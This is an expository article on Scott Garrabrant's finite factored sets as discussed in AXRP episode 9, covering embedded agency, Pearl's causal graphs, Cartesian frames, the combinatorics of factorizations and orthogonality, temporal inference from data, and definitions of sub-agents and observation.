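# Scott Garrabrant on Finite Factored Sets (AXRP Episode 9): The Framework, Its Motivation and Its Later Use

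## The problem before 2021: agents that model themselves, and the limits of causal graphs

Finite factored sets are a mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causality. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with a doctorate in combinatorics from UCLA, introduced them in May 2021 as an alternative to the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In June 2021 Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, interviewed Garrabrant for episode 9 of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. Filan's transcript is titled *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. The framework replaces a diagram of arrows with a finite set viewed as a product, much as the points of a plane can be viewed as pairs of coordinates. Garrabrant wanted it for studying agents that are part of the world they reason about,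 and most of the unusual features of the mathematics come from difficulties he met in that work.

### Agents inside their own world

Most formal theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent, Alexei, with one inside the world, Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and embedded agency is the study of agents like her. Her choice is a fact about the environment rather than an input to a function, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot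 store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and she can reason about herself and change herself.

Self-knowledge causes trouble even in a trivial decision. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, cares only about money, and knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To evaluate the other option, it needs the expected payoff given that it takes the five. Calculating that means dividing by the probability of taking the five, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each action would yield, and takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a long enough search will find a proof that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing. The agent then takes the five. This makes the proven statement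 true, since any "if" statement with a false first half is true.

Garrabrant came to think the trouble lay in the concept of time. In *Saving Time* (2021), a post on MIRI's website, he wrote that his best short definition of agency is "time travel", because an agent models the consequences of its actions and uses the model to choose, so that in some sense a later event causes an earlier one. Learning and commitment also happen over time, and he suspected that many theories of learning were subtly confused because they assumed a confused notion of time. He needed an exact account of "before" and "after", and the best one available was Pearl's.

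### What causal graphs can infer

A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Pearl's usual illustration, which *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* retells, has three variables: whether it rained, whether a sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet. The sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather. Rain and the sprinkler each have an arrow to wet grass.

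d-separation is the rule for reading off such a graph which variables must be independent. Pearl's blog gives a plain version of it, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000). A path between two variables is any unbroken run of arrows, whichever way they point. A variable on the path where two arrowheads meet is a collider. As long as nobody has measured anything, colliders block a path and all other variables leave it open. Measurement reverses this: a measured variable that is not a collider blocks the path, while a collider stops blocking once someone measures it or one of its effects. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them has a block somewhere.

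In a numerical version of the lawn example, it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on 20%, and either is enough to wet the grass. Learning only whether the sprinkler ran leaves the chance of rain at 30%, because wet grass is a collider and blocks the only path between them. Seeing wet grass raises the chance of rain to about 68%. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler ran, the chance drops back to 30%, and if they learn that it did not, rain is certain. The two independent causes become dependent once the observer knows their common effect.

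The rule also works in reverse, which is the part Garrabrant values. A statistician who has only the table of frequencies can see that rain and sprinkler are independent overall but dependent among the days with wet grass. Of all the graphs on these three variables, only the one with both arrows pointing at the grass fits the table without a numerical coincidence. The statistician can therefore conclude that the wet grass comes last, without recording any times or intervening on the sprinkler. Other patterns are less informative. A chain from A through B to C, the same chain reversed, and a fork from B to both A and C all make A and C independent given B, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish them.

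When Filan asked what was good about Pearl's work, Garrabrant pointed to chapter 2 of *Causality*, where Pearl infers temporal structure from probabilities. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* describes it as the book's only chapter about discovering the graph, with the others covering what follows from a graph one already partly knows. During Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Ramana Kumar objected that Pearl must also need data from interventions. Andrew Critch replied that for some graphs the joint distribution is enough, except in cases of probability zero.

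### The loop

Filan is playing Go. He predicts what will happen if he plays a certain move, plays it because of that prediction, and then what he predicted happens. If his prediction is an abstraction of the real outcome, meaning a less detailed function of it, then a graph should have an arrow from the outcome to the prediction. There are also arrows from the prediction to the move and from the move to the outcome. The three arrows form a cycle, which Pearl's definition forbids.

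Garrabrant told Filan that he had been trying to get rid of this loop for at least three years. Around 2016, people working on decision theory had experimented with graphs that allow cycles. He came to think that a cycle often comes from mistakenly treating a variable and a coarser version of it as the same variable. In the Go example, a rough picture of the outcome comes first, then the move, then the full outcome, so there is no cycle. He proposes a general principle that a coarse description never comes later than a more detailed description of the same thing.

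The same treatment seems to work for another case in the MIRI post, in which two programs play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem ensures that both find the proof. Garrabrant would say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the actual runs of the two programs, even though each program's cooperation appears to cause the other's.

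Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, and a wrong prediction of a Go game is not a coarse version of the game that follows. Garrabrant agreed, but said that determinism is still common in the models people use. Two pocket calculators are not strictly bound to agree, for example, but in any high-level description they are. He added that to the extent that a prediction is only a noisy approximation, there would not really be an arrow between it and the outcome. This seems right, but it means that the repair only covers part of the example that prompted it. Players who misjudge a position also act on their predictions, and the principle about coarse and detailed versions does not determine where those predictions go.

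### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle in decision theory, is a harder test of the diagnosis. In Filan's telling, an agent called Omega simulates Filan and then offers him two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000, and the other is closed. Omega has put a lot of money in the closed box if it found that Filan would take only that box, and almost none if it found he would take both. Physically, Omega fills the box before Filan chooses. But if Filan reasons that the contents are already fixed and takes both, he gets little. He would do better to think of his decision as coming first, in what Garrabrant calls logical time.

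Filan asked what Omega's prediction could be leaving out if it is always right. Garrabrant did not think it had to leave anything out. A single variable, what Filan does, sits at one point in logical time and affects both how Omega fills the box and Filan's act of choosing. This structure is a fork, which any causal graph can contain. The case only feels like a loop because logical time and physical time run in different directions.

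If Filan can partly simulate Omega, however, he may find a prediction of the choice he is now making, and his action then depends on a prediction that depends on his action. Garrabrant thinks the loop is real in this case and that only different levels of detail can undo it. Filan's simulation of Omega is part of his own computation, so the prediction inside it cannot reproduce that computation step by step. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent "can't fit inside its own head". Filan must instead find an abstract fact about what he will do, and this fact comes before the full run of his reasoning, which contains it.

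The argument about size shows that the prediction must omit something, but not that it omits the part that matters. "Takes one box" is a single bit that anyone can hold in their head, so Filan could read it and do the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant had dealt with such an agent two years earlier. If it always does the reverse of what it hears, the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep quiet, so the scenario as described cannot occur. If an agent does go along with some predictions, a predictor can steer it by choosing which of the consistent predictions to reveal. Putting the coarse fact first gives a sensible order to the cases that can occur, but it does not determine which cases those are.

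### Two complaints against Pearl

Garrabrant's first objection to adding coarse variables to a causal graph is that a coarse variable is a function of the detailed one, and the inference he admires in chapter 2 breaks down when variables are functions of one another. In the extreme case, X′ is an exact copy of X, and Y depends on X. Once we know either X or X′, learning the other tells us nothing more about Y, so the method finds no arrow between Y and either of them. That would make Y independent of both, which it isn't. No graph on the three variables fits, and a general form of this failure became a theorem in 2024.

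Drawing the graph by hand instead of inferring it is also difficult. An arrow that follows the function goes from the detailed variable to the coarse one, but in every example above the coarse one has to come first. The MIRI post considers drawing a path from coarse to detailed instead. But the detailed variable still determines the coarse one, so we can always add a second copy of the coarse variable after it. The two copies contain the same information, and Garrabrant could find nothing to prevent us from swapping them.

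His other complaint is that Pearl's method starts with the variables already chosen. It takes a collection of variables and a joint distribution over them, and people tend to notice only the distribution. In the talk, Garrabrant called this "kind of cheating", since whoever supplied the variables had already decided how to divide up the world. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons correctly from the wrong variables. In a comment under the talk, he considered the textbook graph linking smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, and asked what would happen if someone instead used the amount of bad stuff in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer as variables. The results of Pearl's method depend on the choice of variables, which the data do not determine.

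One could try to do without the list by starting from the set of possible outcomes and admitting every variable definable on it. Two yes-or-no questions give four outcomes, which can be divided into groups in 15 ways, each of them a variable of sorts. Most of the 15 are functions of others, so addressing the complaint about the list raises the complaint about determinism. Garrabrant presents the two complaints in that order in the paper. He concedes in a footnote that the early chapters of *Causality* lack tools for variables that are functions of others only if one has no data from interventions.

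He was less sure which of these was his real disagreement with Pearl. When Filan pressed him on determinism, he said he was "dancing around" the true crux, which was something like variable non-realism, the view that there is nothing to a variable beyond its information content. In a causal graph, one can ask whether Y depends directly on X or on its copy X′, but Garrabrant thinks the question makes no sense because X and X′ are the same variable. A little later he said that determinism was in one way the crux and in another a distraction from it, and that he was not really sure. He was firmer in what he wrote under the talk, where he named the realism of variables as the largest difference.

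A commenter there called cousin_it described a drawback of variable non-realism. Bob looks into ten envelopes and tells Alice what was in three of them. Physically, Bob's knowledge causes Alice's. But Alice's information is part of Bob's, so if only information counts, hers comes first. It also comes first if Alice opened the three envelopes herself and told Bob, so the view gives the same order for two stories that most people would call causally opposite. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of why he spoke of time rather than causality.

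### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant had already tried once to rebuild these notions from simpler parts. In October 2020 he presented Cartesian frames, which start from what an agent could choose. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function

A × E → W

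that gives the world resulting from each combination. One can write it as a table. If the rows are "umbrella" and "no umbrella" and the columns are "rain" and "sun", the cells are four worlds. Nothing in the table is labelled as an input, an output or a moment in time. Garrabrant wanted to derive those. Suppose the agent can look outside first: the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". He turned this around and made it a definition, on which an agent observes a fact when, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one if the fact holds and the other if it does not. It follows that, so long as the set E is not empty, no agent can observe a fact that it also controls. Frames also allow for coarser and finer sets of worlds, and for agents that are parts of other agents.

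*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduces the table with Newcomb's problem. The rows are taking one box and taking both, and the columns are money in the closed box and no money. The table has a cell for each of the four combinations, but two of them never happen if Omega, the predictor, never errs. The notation lets the agent's part and the environment's part vary independently, and that independence is in doubt in a world that contains good predictors of the agent.

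Garrabrant's dissatisfaction, as he described it to Filan, was more abstract. He had set out to treat less as basic, but had ended up treating the function from A × E to W as basic. He reasoned that a function is only a relation that meets certain conditions. He wanted to describe the product A × E in the same way, as an ordinary set that meets further conditions that let us imagine changing the agent's part while the environment's part stays fixed. Late in 2020 he began to look for those conditions. This led him to a notion of independence that involves no probabilities, which he called orthogonality, and finite factored sets grew out of it.

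## May to September 2021: the mathematics of finite factored sets

MIRI published Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* on 23 May 2021, and his paper *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* followed in September with the full proofs. The talk begins with a short lecture in pure combinatorics on how to write a set as a product, then derives a notion of time from the product. The set of two-bit strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, is enough to show almost all of this.

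### Partitions and factorizations

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts so that every element lies in exactly one of them. It amounts to a question about an element that someone has hidden, with the parts as the possible answers. Three partitions of the strings matter here:

- X, the first bit, with parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- Y, the second bit, with parts {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- V, whether the bits differ, with parts {00, 11} for no and {01, 10} for yes

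A partition with only one part is trivial, since it asks a question with only one answer.

A factorization is a set of non-trivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element. X and Y form a factorization. For example, "first bit 1" and "second bit 0" leave only the string 10. X and V also form one, as do Y and V. For X and V, "first bit 1" and "the bits differ" again leave only 10. X alone is not a factorization, because "first bit 1" leaves two strings. X, Y and V together are not one either, because no string satisfies "first bit 0", "second bit 0" and "the bits differ". The only other factorization is the trivial one, whose single factor puts each string in its own part, so the set has four factorizations. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

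*Finite Factored Sets* presents factorization as the multiplicative counterpart of partition. A partition expresses a set as a sum of its parts, and a factorization expresses it as a product, so the numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the size of the set. A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization. A six-element set has 61 factorizations. Six elements can be arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns in 720 ways, but reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the factorization, so there are 720 / (2 × 6) = 60 nontrivial factorizations, plus the trivial one. A twelve-element set has 13,638,241 factorizations.

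Garrabrant was surprised to find this sequence missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where combinatorialists check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. The encyclopedia had more than 300,000 entries, and the count of partitions was entry 110. He added the count of factorizations on 30 April 2021.

One reader in *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary* thought it easier to start with a coordinate system, in which each factor is an axis and each element is a point. This description is equivalent to the one using partitions. For Garrabrant's purposes, partitions have the advantage that two variables that always give the same information are the same partition, so there is no need to ask which comes first.

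### Factors and nodes

The factors are closer to independent sources of randomness than to the nodes of a causal graph. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the difference this way in the comments under *Finite Factored Sets*. A causal graph with N nodes amounts to a model with 2N variables, because each node has its own noise variable, and the node's value is a function of that noise and of the nodes with arrows into it. A factored set keeps the independent noise variables and drops the graph, so whatever we observe can be any function of the noise.

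In the lawn example, the graph has three nodes but the factored set has two factors, rain and sprinkler. Wet grass is a coarser question about the pair. If a neighbour sometimes waters the lawn at random, that adds a third factor, but wet grass is still not a factor.

### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are X and V, the history of X is {X}. The history of Y is {X, V}, because determining the second bit requires both the first bit and whether the two bits differ.

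There is always a smallest set of factors that determines a variable, and the proof relies on the product structure. Suppose the factors in a set C determine some variable, and so do the factors in a set D. Take two elements s and t that agree on every factor common to C and D. Because the set is a product, it contains a hybrid that takes its C-factors from s and all its other factors from t. Garrabrant calls the function that builds such hybrids the chimera function. The hybrid agrees with s on C and with t on D, so the variable has the same value at s, at the hybrid and at t. The factors common to C and D therefore determine the variable on their own.

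Two variables are orthogonal when their histories share no factors, which later papers call structural independence. X is before Y when the history of X is a subset of the history of Y, and strictly before Y when the history of Y also contains other factors. In the talk, Garrabrant compared histories to past light cones in relativity. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so it also contains the past light cone of any earlier event within it.

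The order depends on which factorization one starts from. For the two-bit strings:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of V | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | X, Y | X and Y before V |
| X and V | X | X, V | V | X and V before Y |
| Y and V | Y, V | Y | V | Y and V before X |
| One factor with four parts | that factor | that factor | that factor | none |

A larger example in the talk is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, a cell after one step has a history of nine starting cells. The same cell a step later has a history of 25, which includes those nine, so the earlier state also comes first in Garrabrant's sense of time. The commenter cousin_it asked whether another factorization might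 put a later step before an earlier one. Garrabrant agreed that there was "an obnoxious number" of factorizations of a large computation, all with different orders. The definitions do not determine which factorization to use, so any claim about real temporal order has to come from data or from knowledge of the situation.

It follows quickly from the definitions that a coarse variable never comes strictly after a more detailed version of itself, since whatever determines the detailed variable also determines the coarse one. Garrabrant had needed this principle for the Go player's prediction, and here it is a theorem. It also follows that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Time order can therefore be derived from orthogonality, which is useful because data can provide evidence of orthogonality.

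### Conditioning on what one knows

Two coin tosses can be represented by two factors, X and Y, one for each coin. These factors are orthogonal, but if we learn that the coins match, we can infer the second coin from the first. A definition of orthogonality given an event must therefore account for dependence that the event creates between factors.

Garrabrant defines the history of a variable given an event E as the smallest set C of factors that meets two conditions. Within E, the factors in C must determine the variable. Also, combining the values of the factors in C from one element of E with the values of the remaining factors from another must always give an element of E. Suppose E is "the coins match", or {00, 11}. X alone determines the first coin, but combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E. The history of the first coin given E must therefore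 contain both factors, and so must the history of the second coin. The histories overlap, so the coins are not orthogonal given that they match.

In the talk, Garrabrant did not try to motivate the mixing requirement, except to point out that there might be no smallest set without it. For example, once we know that the coins match, either X or Y alone determines the first coin, but the sets {X} and {Y} have no element in common.

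Wet grass works the same way. Combining a rainy day without the sprinkler and a rainless day with it can give a day with neither, when the grass stays dry. Conditioning on wet grass therefore makes rain and the sprinkler dependent, as with a collider in Pearl's graphs. Conditioning can also make variables orthogonal. Two Game of Life cells whose histories overlap in two starting cells become orthogonal once we know those starting cells' values. Variables are orthogonal given a variable Z when they are orthogonal given every value of Z.

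### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution fits a factored set if it makes the factors independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts it lies in. According to the fundamental theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if every fitting distribution satisfies

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z of the three variables. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence. The theorem does for factored sets what a similar theorem about d-separation does for graphs.

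The proof replaces probabilities with letters. Each part of each factor gets a letter, so two coins need four: x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁. An element is the product of its letters, and an event is the sum of its elements:

first coin is 0: x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁)

coins match: x₀y₀ + x₁y₁

Replacing the letters with numbers gives the probability of the event. The polynomial for "first coin is 0" factors into a piece about the first coin and a piece about the second. The polynomial for "coins match" does not factor, which reflects the link between the coins in that event.

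One direction of the proof assumes that X and Y have disjoint histories given z. The polynomial for each of the four events in the equation is then a product of two smaller polynomials, with the factors divided between them in the same way each time. Both sides of the equation are products of the same smaller polynomials, so they are equal whatever the probabilities are.

For the converse, suppose the equation holds in every fitting distribution. The difference between its two sides is then a polynomial that is zero for all positive values of the letters. Only the zero polynomial does that, so the two sides are the same polynomial. Polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible pieces in only one way. Each irreducible piece of the polynomial for z involves its own group of factors, and it must divide the polynomial for "x and z" for every x, or the one for "y and z" for every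 y. Otherwise there would be an x and a y for which it divides neither polynomial, and it could not divide their product. If the piece divides the polynomial for every x, then its factors make no difference to X once we know z, so they are not in the history of X given z. The same holds for Y, so no factor can be in both histories.

To check this with the matching coins, let x be "first coin is 0", y "second coin is 0" and z "coins match". The left side is x₀y₀ · x₀y₀ and the right side is x₀y₀ · (x₀y₀ + x₁y₁). They differ by x₀x₁y₀y₁, which is zero only if one of the coins is certain to land one way.

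### Inferring time from two bits

The theorem concerns all fitting distributions, but a statistician has only one. To infer orthogonality from an independence in the data, the statistician has to assume that the distribution is in general position, meaning that none of its independences is just a numerical coincidence. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption.

The observed outcomes may also not show all of the structure, so Garrabrant looks for a model, which is a factored set together with a function from its elements to the outcomes, rather than a factorization of the outcomes themselves. In the comments he gave the example of flipping a biased coin, then rolling a six-sided die if it lands heads or a ten-sided die if tails. There are 16 observable outcomes, but the natural model has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 elements, because each element also specifies what the other die would have shown.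 If any model agrees with the data, infinitely many do. One variable counts as earlier than another only if it comes earlier in all of them.

In the paper's first example, the data show that X, the first bit, is independent of V, whether the bits differ. Suppose P(X=1) = 0.3 and P(V=1) = 0.2. The strings then have these probabilities:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

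The second bit is 1 with probability 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. The bits are dependent, since Y is 1 in 80% of cases when X is 1 and in 20% when X is 0. Given only X and Y, Pearl's method cannot order them, because there might be an arrow from X to Y or from Y to X, or a third variable might influence both.

Garrabrant's argument uses only the histories. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or the history of V. X and V are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and the whole history of X must lie inside the history of Y. By the same reasoning with X and V exchanged, the history of V also lies inside the history of Y. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in the history of Y but not in the history of X. X is therefore strictly before Y in every model.

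A commenter called acgt asked what the factorization was contributing here, since two variables are independent and a third depends on both. This is a good question because Pearl's method would have reached the same order if given V as a third variable. X and V are independent overall but dependent given Y, just as rain and the sprinkler are dependent given wet grass. The gain in this example comes from considering V when nobody has listed it. Garrabrant replied with his two complaints against Pearl, and gave the one about coarse variables as his main reason for preferring the framework.

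The paper's second example adds a third bit, Z, which is independent of X and of V once Y is known. Given only the three bits, Pearl's method would find a chain with Y in the middle but could not determine which end came first. Garrabrant includes V and proves that X is before Y and Y is before Z. His model has twelve elements for eight observable strings. Its factors are X, V and a three-way choice that sets Z to 0, sets it to 1 or makes it copy Y.

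He also interprets the two-bit result as a way to tell natural concepts from contrived ones. His example is a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he calls it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. One could describe the symbol by its number and whether it is grue, but from data in general position one can infer, without assuming it in advance, that colour comes strictly before grueness. In this sense, colour is the more basic concept.

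### Fair coins

If P(X=1) is instead 0.5 and P(V=1) stays at 0.2, the strings have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and Y is also 1 half the time. V is still independent of X, but it is now independent of Y as well, because the probability that Y is 1 and the bits differ is 0.1, which is 0.5 × 0.2. If we read both independences as orthogonality, the history of V shares no factors with the history of X or the history of Y. But X and Y together determine V, so V's history can contain only factors from theirs. V's history must then be empty, which would make V constant. Since V isn't constant, no model fits.

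The contradiction arises because a variable orthogonal to X and to Y is always orthogonal to the pair, a property that probabilistic independence lacks. V, which indicates whether the two bits differ, is the standard counterexample, since it is independent of each bit but determined by the pair.

General position excludes this case, because the extra independence disappears if P(X=1) moves at all from 0.5. With a finite sample, however, a near-coincidence is almost as troublesome as an exact one. At P(X=1) = 0.49, the bits differ in 20.6% of cases when Y is 1 and in 19.4% when Y is 0. A statistician would need roughly 15,000 observations for that gap to reach two standard errors, and someone with fewer might well record an orthogonality that does not exist.

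### Objections under the talk

In the comments under *Finite Factored Sets*, cousin_it raised the most serious challenge to the inference claim. Any two yes-or-no variables that are each true half the time, such as being above the median height and being above the median age, satisfy the condition for X to be before Y, even if they are dependent. Applied without care, the method would put height before age and, by symmetry, age before height. Garrabrant replied that one should not use probabilities of one half in this framework without a specific reason, and that Pearl's theory also concerns probabilities in general position. He suggested that factored sets with added symmetries might handle such cases.

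cousin_it accepted that exact coincidences are negligibly rare but doubted that the useful cases were any less special. Let X be whether someone has a car on Monday, and Y whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without cars buy them at a different rate from that at which owners give theirs up, X is not independent of whether the two days differ. Monday still comes first, but the two-bit argument gives no result. In the numerical example it worked because the second bit differed from the first 20% of the time whatever the first bit was. That is a coincidence too, unless the difference really has a source of its own. cousin_it wanted to know which real situations had this particular kind of general position.

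Garrabrant answered that the argument infers time from independence and not the reverse, so the car example does not contradict it. He added that general position is always relative to a kind of structure. A distribution may be typical of those that fit some causal graph, or only of those that fit some factored set. This is a fair defence, since independence between rain and the sprinkler is just as exceptional among all possible distributions, and Pearl's method depends on it. But pairs of causes like rain and the sprinkler are easy to think of, while it is harder to think of everyday pairs in which one variable is independent of whether it matches the other, and Garrabrant did not give any in his reply.

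The same commenter raised a problem from physics. If a closed system runs for long enough, its parts look uncorrelated, so the method might mistake the final state for the independent sources. Garrabrant thought that such independences would be only approximate. He described a system of two cells in which the first never changes and the second, at each step, becomes 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If the cells start independently with the probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 from the example above, they are dependent after one step. The starting state can then be identified as the one in which the cells were independent, even though the rule is reversible. If both cells start as fair coins, every state looks alike and the starting state can't be identified. For a large system, the statistician again has to distinguish exact independence from a very weak dependence.

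Koen Holtman, another commenter, thought the framework's name drew attention to the step of splitting the world into variables, and to the fact that a different split may lead to a very different causal graph. Holtman left open whether the name should stress that step, since Garrabrant also spends a lot of time on an equivalent of the graph's arrows. Christiano thought history was the most natural way to recover something like causal structure when some variables determine others, and said he saw no major downsides. The example of Alice, Bob and the envelopes made cousin_it doubt that "before" meant anything a scientist could use. Asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before", Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign."

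He offered partial answers. If X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y is also useless for learning about X, even when combined with other things orthogonal to Y. If the world also divides into variables that fit a causal graph without determinism or accidental independences, and X and Y are among them, then the graph has a path of arrows from X to Y. A scientist could test for that path by intervening on X, but only after finding the graph's variables, a step Garrabrant had hoped to avoid.

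## June 2021: the uses and limits Garrabrant described in the interview

Garrabrant built his talk around inferring time from data because it was concrete, but near the end of the interview he said he mainly wanted to use factored sets to model agents. He did not expect to work much with probability. He had extracted the purely combinatorial part of independence, and he hoped to use it in place of the graphs people now use to model agents, in which arrows stand for influence or the flow of information. Graphs handle coarser descriptions of the same agent badly, but a factored set represents both the agent and its coarser description as partitions, without arrows.

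He had not fully made the switch himself. When he thought through one of his own examples of inferring time, he still pictured a graph. He thought this was a bad sign, but a weak one because the idea was so new. He found screening off especially hard to picture without a graph. X screens off Y from Z when Y and Z are orthogonal given X. On a graph, one can see X blocking the path between Y and Z.

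### Sub-agents

Garrabrant's definition of a sub-agent relies on screening off. He adapted it from Cartesian frames, where he and his colleagues give a short definition using a frame called ⊥. In ⊥, the agent picks a world and the environment makes no difference. C is a sub-agent of D if every morphism (a structure-preserving map) from C to ⊥ factors through D. Such a morphism amounts to fixing one environment that C might face, so that each of C's options leads to a definite world. The definition therefore requires that C's options always lead to worlds through D's options.

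In a factored set, the partitions C, D and W represent the smaller agent's choices, the larger agent's choices, and whatever matters about the world. C is a sub-agent of D when C is orthogonal to W given D. Garrabrant's example is a tightly run team whose internal discussions never leave its own platform. Once we know the team's official output, we learn nothing more about the world from what one member said internally.

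For instance, suppose a committee of two approves a project only if both members vote yes. The factors are the two votes and the weather, and W consists of the committee's decision and the weather. If the committee rejects the project, we can infer from the first member's yes vote that the second voted no, but we learn nothing about W. Given a rejection, the history of the first vote contains both votes, while the history of W contains only the weather. Given an approval, the first vote must be yes, so its history is empty. The first member is therefore a sub-agent of the committee. If she also emails her vote to a client, and W includes what the client knows, the histories overlap and she is no longer a sub-agent.

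Orthogonality is symmetric, so C and W can be swapped. The world is then a sub-agent of the committee with respect to the member's vote, which Filan found strange. He asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents would break the symmetry. Garrabrant saw no good reason to, because he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. But he said that something might be lost in the translation from Cartesian frames, where the relation is not symmetric.

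Filan's worry seems justified. Members of a closed team meet the definition's condition, but so do many things that belong to no team. In any causal chain, the middle variable screens off the first from the last, so the definition makes rainfall a sub-agent of a river's level with respect to flooding. Garrabrant himself pointed out that any two partitions, taken together, form a super-agent of each.

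He mentioned a companion definition of observation, which Garrabrant spells out in the September paper. An agent A observes an event E, with respect to W, when two conditions hold:

- A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
- A is orthogonal to W given that E does not happen.

The agent can then safely assume E, because its choice cannot affect E and, if E is false, makes no difference to anything it cares about. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see the money, but its choice affects whether the money is there. The first condition fails, so the agent does not observe the contents in this sense. The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's policy for tails therefore matters even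 when the coin lands heads.

### Agency as disagreement about time

Factored sets left Garrabrant more confused about how to define an agent. He usually defined agency as time travel, but he had designed the framework to remove the apparent time travel. He hoped to rescue the definition by using the several orders of time that a single factored set can supply. In an agent's internal order, the fact that it is going to eat causes it to drive to the store, while in physical time the drive comes first. He suggested that agents may be things whose different orders of time tend to conflict, but called this "a vague hope".

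The additional orders would come from conditioning. In the paper, Garrabrant defines X as before Y given E when the history of X given E is contained in the history of Y given E. Conditioning can reverse an order. Suppose two envelopes contain numbers and a coin decides which one Bob opens. The number Bob reads depends on both envelopes and the coin, so the pair of numbers in the envelopes comes strictly before Bob's number. But given that the coin picked the first envelope, Bob's number depends only on that envelope, so his number comes strictly before the pair.

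This example involves no planning, so a disagreement between orders is not enough to make something an agent. A case that cousin_it raised under *Finite Factored Sets* supports the same conclusion. Alice opens three envelopes and tells Bob what they contain, but keeps the contents of a fourth to herself. Bob then opens seven more. Alice's knowledge is not before Bob's, but it becomes so if she later forgets the fourth envelope. Garrabrant agreed that the framework's time and physical time disagree here, and only Alice's forgetting causes the disagreement. He would need to say which disagreements indicate agency. In the paper, he leaves open whether conditional time has any important philosophical meaning.

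### Good concepts and the concepts a system uses

Garrabrant told Filan that the strongest case he could make for factored sets was that they are also a theory of "conceptual inference", meaning that they help to find good variables as well as order them. His example was again a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Someone who classifies such symbols by number and by whether they are grue (a green 0 or a blue 1) will generally find a connection between the two. If they then group the 0s that are grue with the 1s that are not, they have reinvented green, which is independent of number, and by the two-bit argument, grueness comes last.

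Grue is a philosophical problem because colour can be defined from number and grueness just as easily as grueness from number and colour. The definitions alone do not show which is basic, but here the statistics do. In the talk, Garrabrant hoped that the framework could do for the claim that blue and grue are indistinguishable what Pearl had done for "correlation does not imply causation".

That is too hopeful for the puzzle as Nelson Goodman posed it in 1955. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. All of them were examined before the date, so the data contain no variation in that respect and there is no independence to test. Garrabrant's version is easier because all four kinds of symbol appear.

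Filan distinguished inferring which concepts are good from the related problem of inferring which concepts a system is using. Garrabrant replied that people studying a neural network may be confused because they treat its neurons as the independent parts, when the neurons could be a grue-like transformation of whatever is really going on. Filan thought existing work on this was somewhat ad hoc. Chris Olah and collaborators, for example, had used non-negative matrix factorization to find important combinations of neurons, apparently because it gave good results rather than because of any theory. Other researchers listed the concepts they believed in and checked whether single neurons or random combinations of neurons matched them better. Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly, and offered it as a proof of concept.

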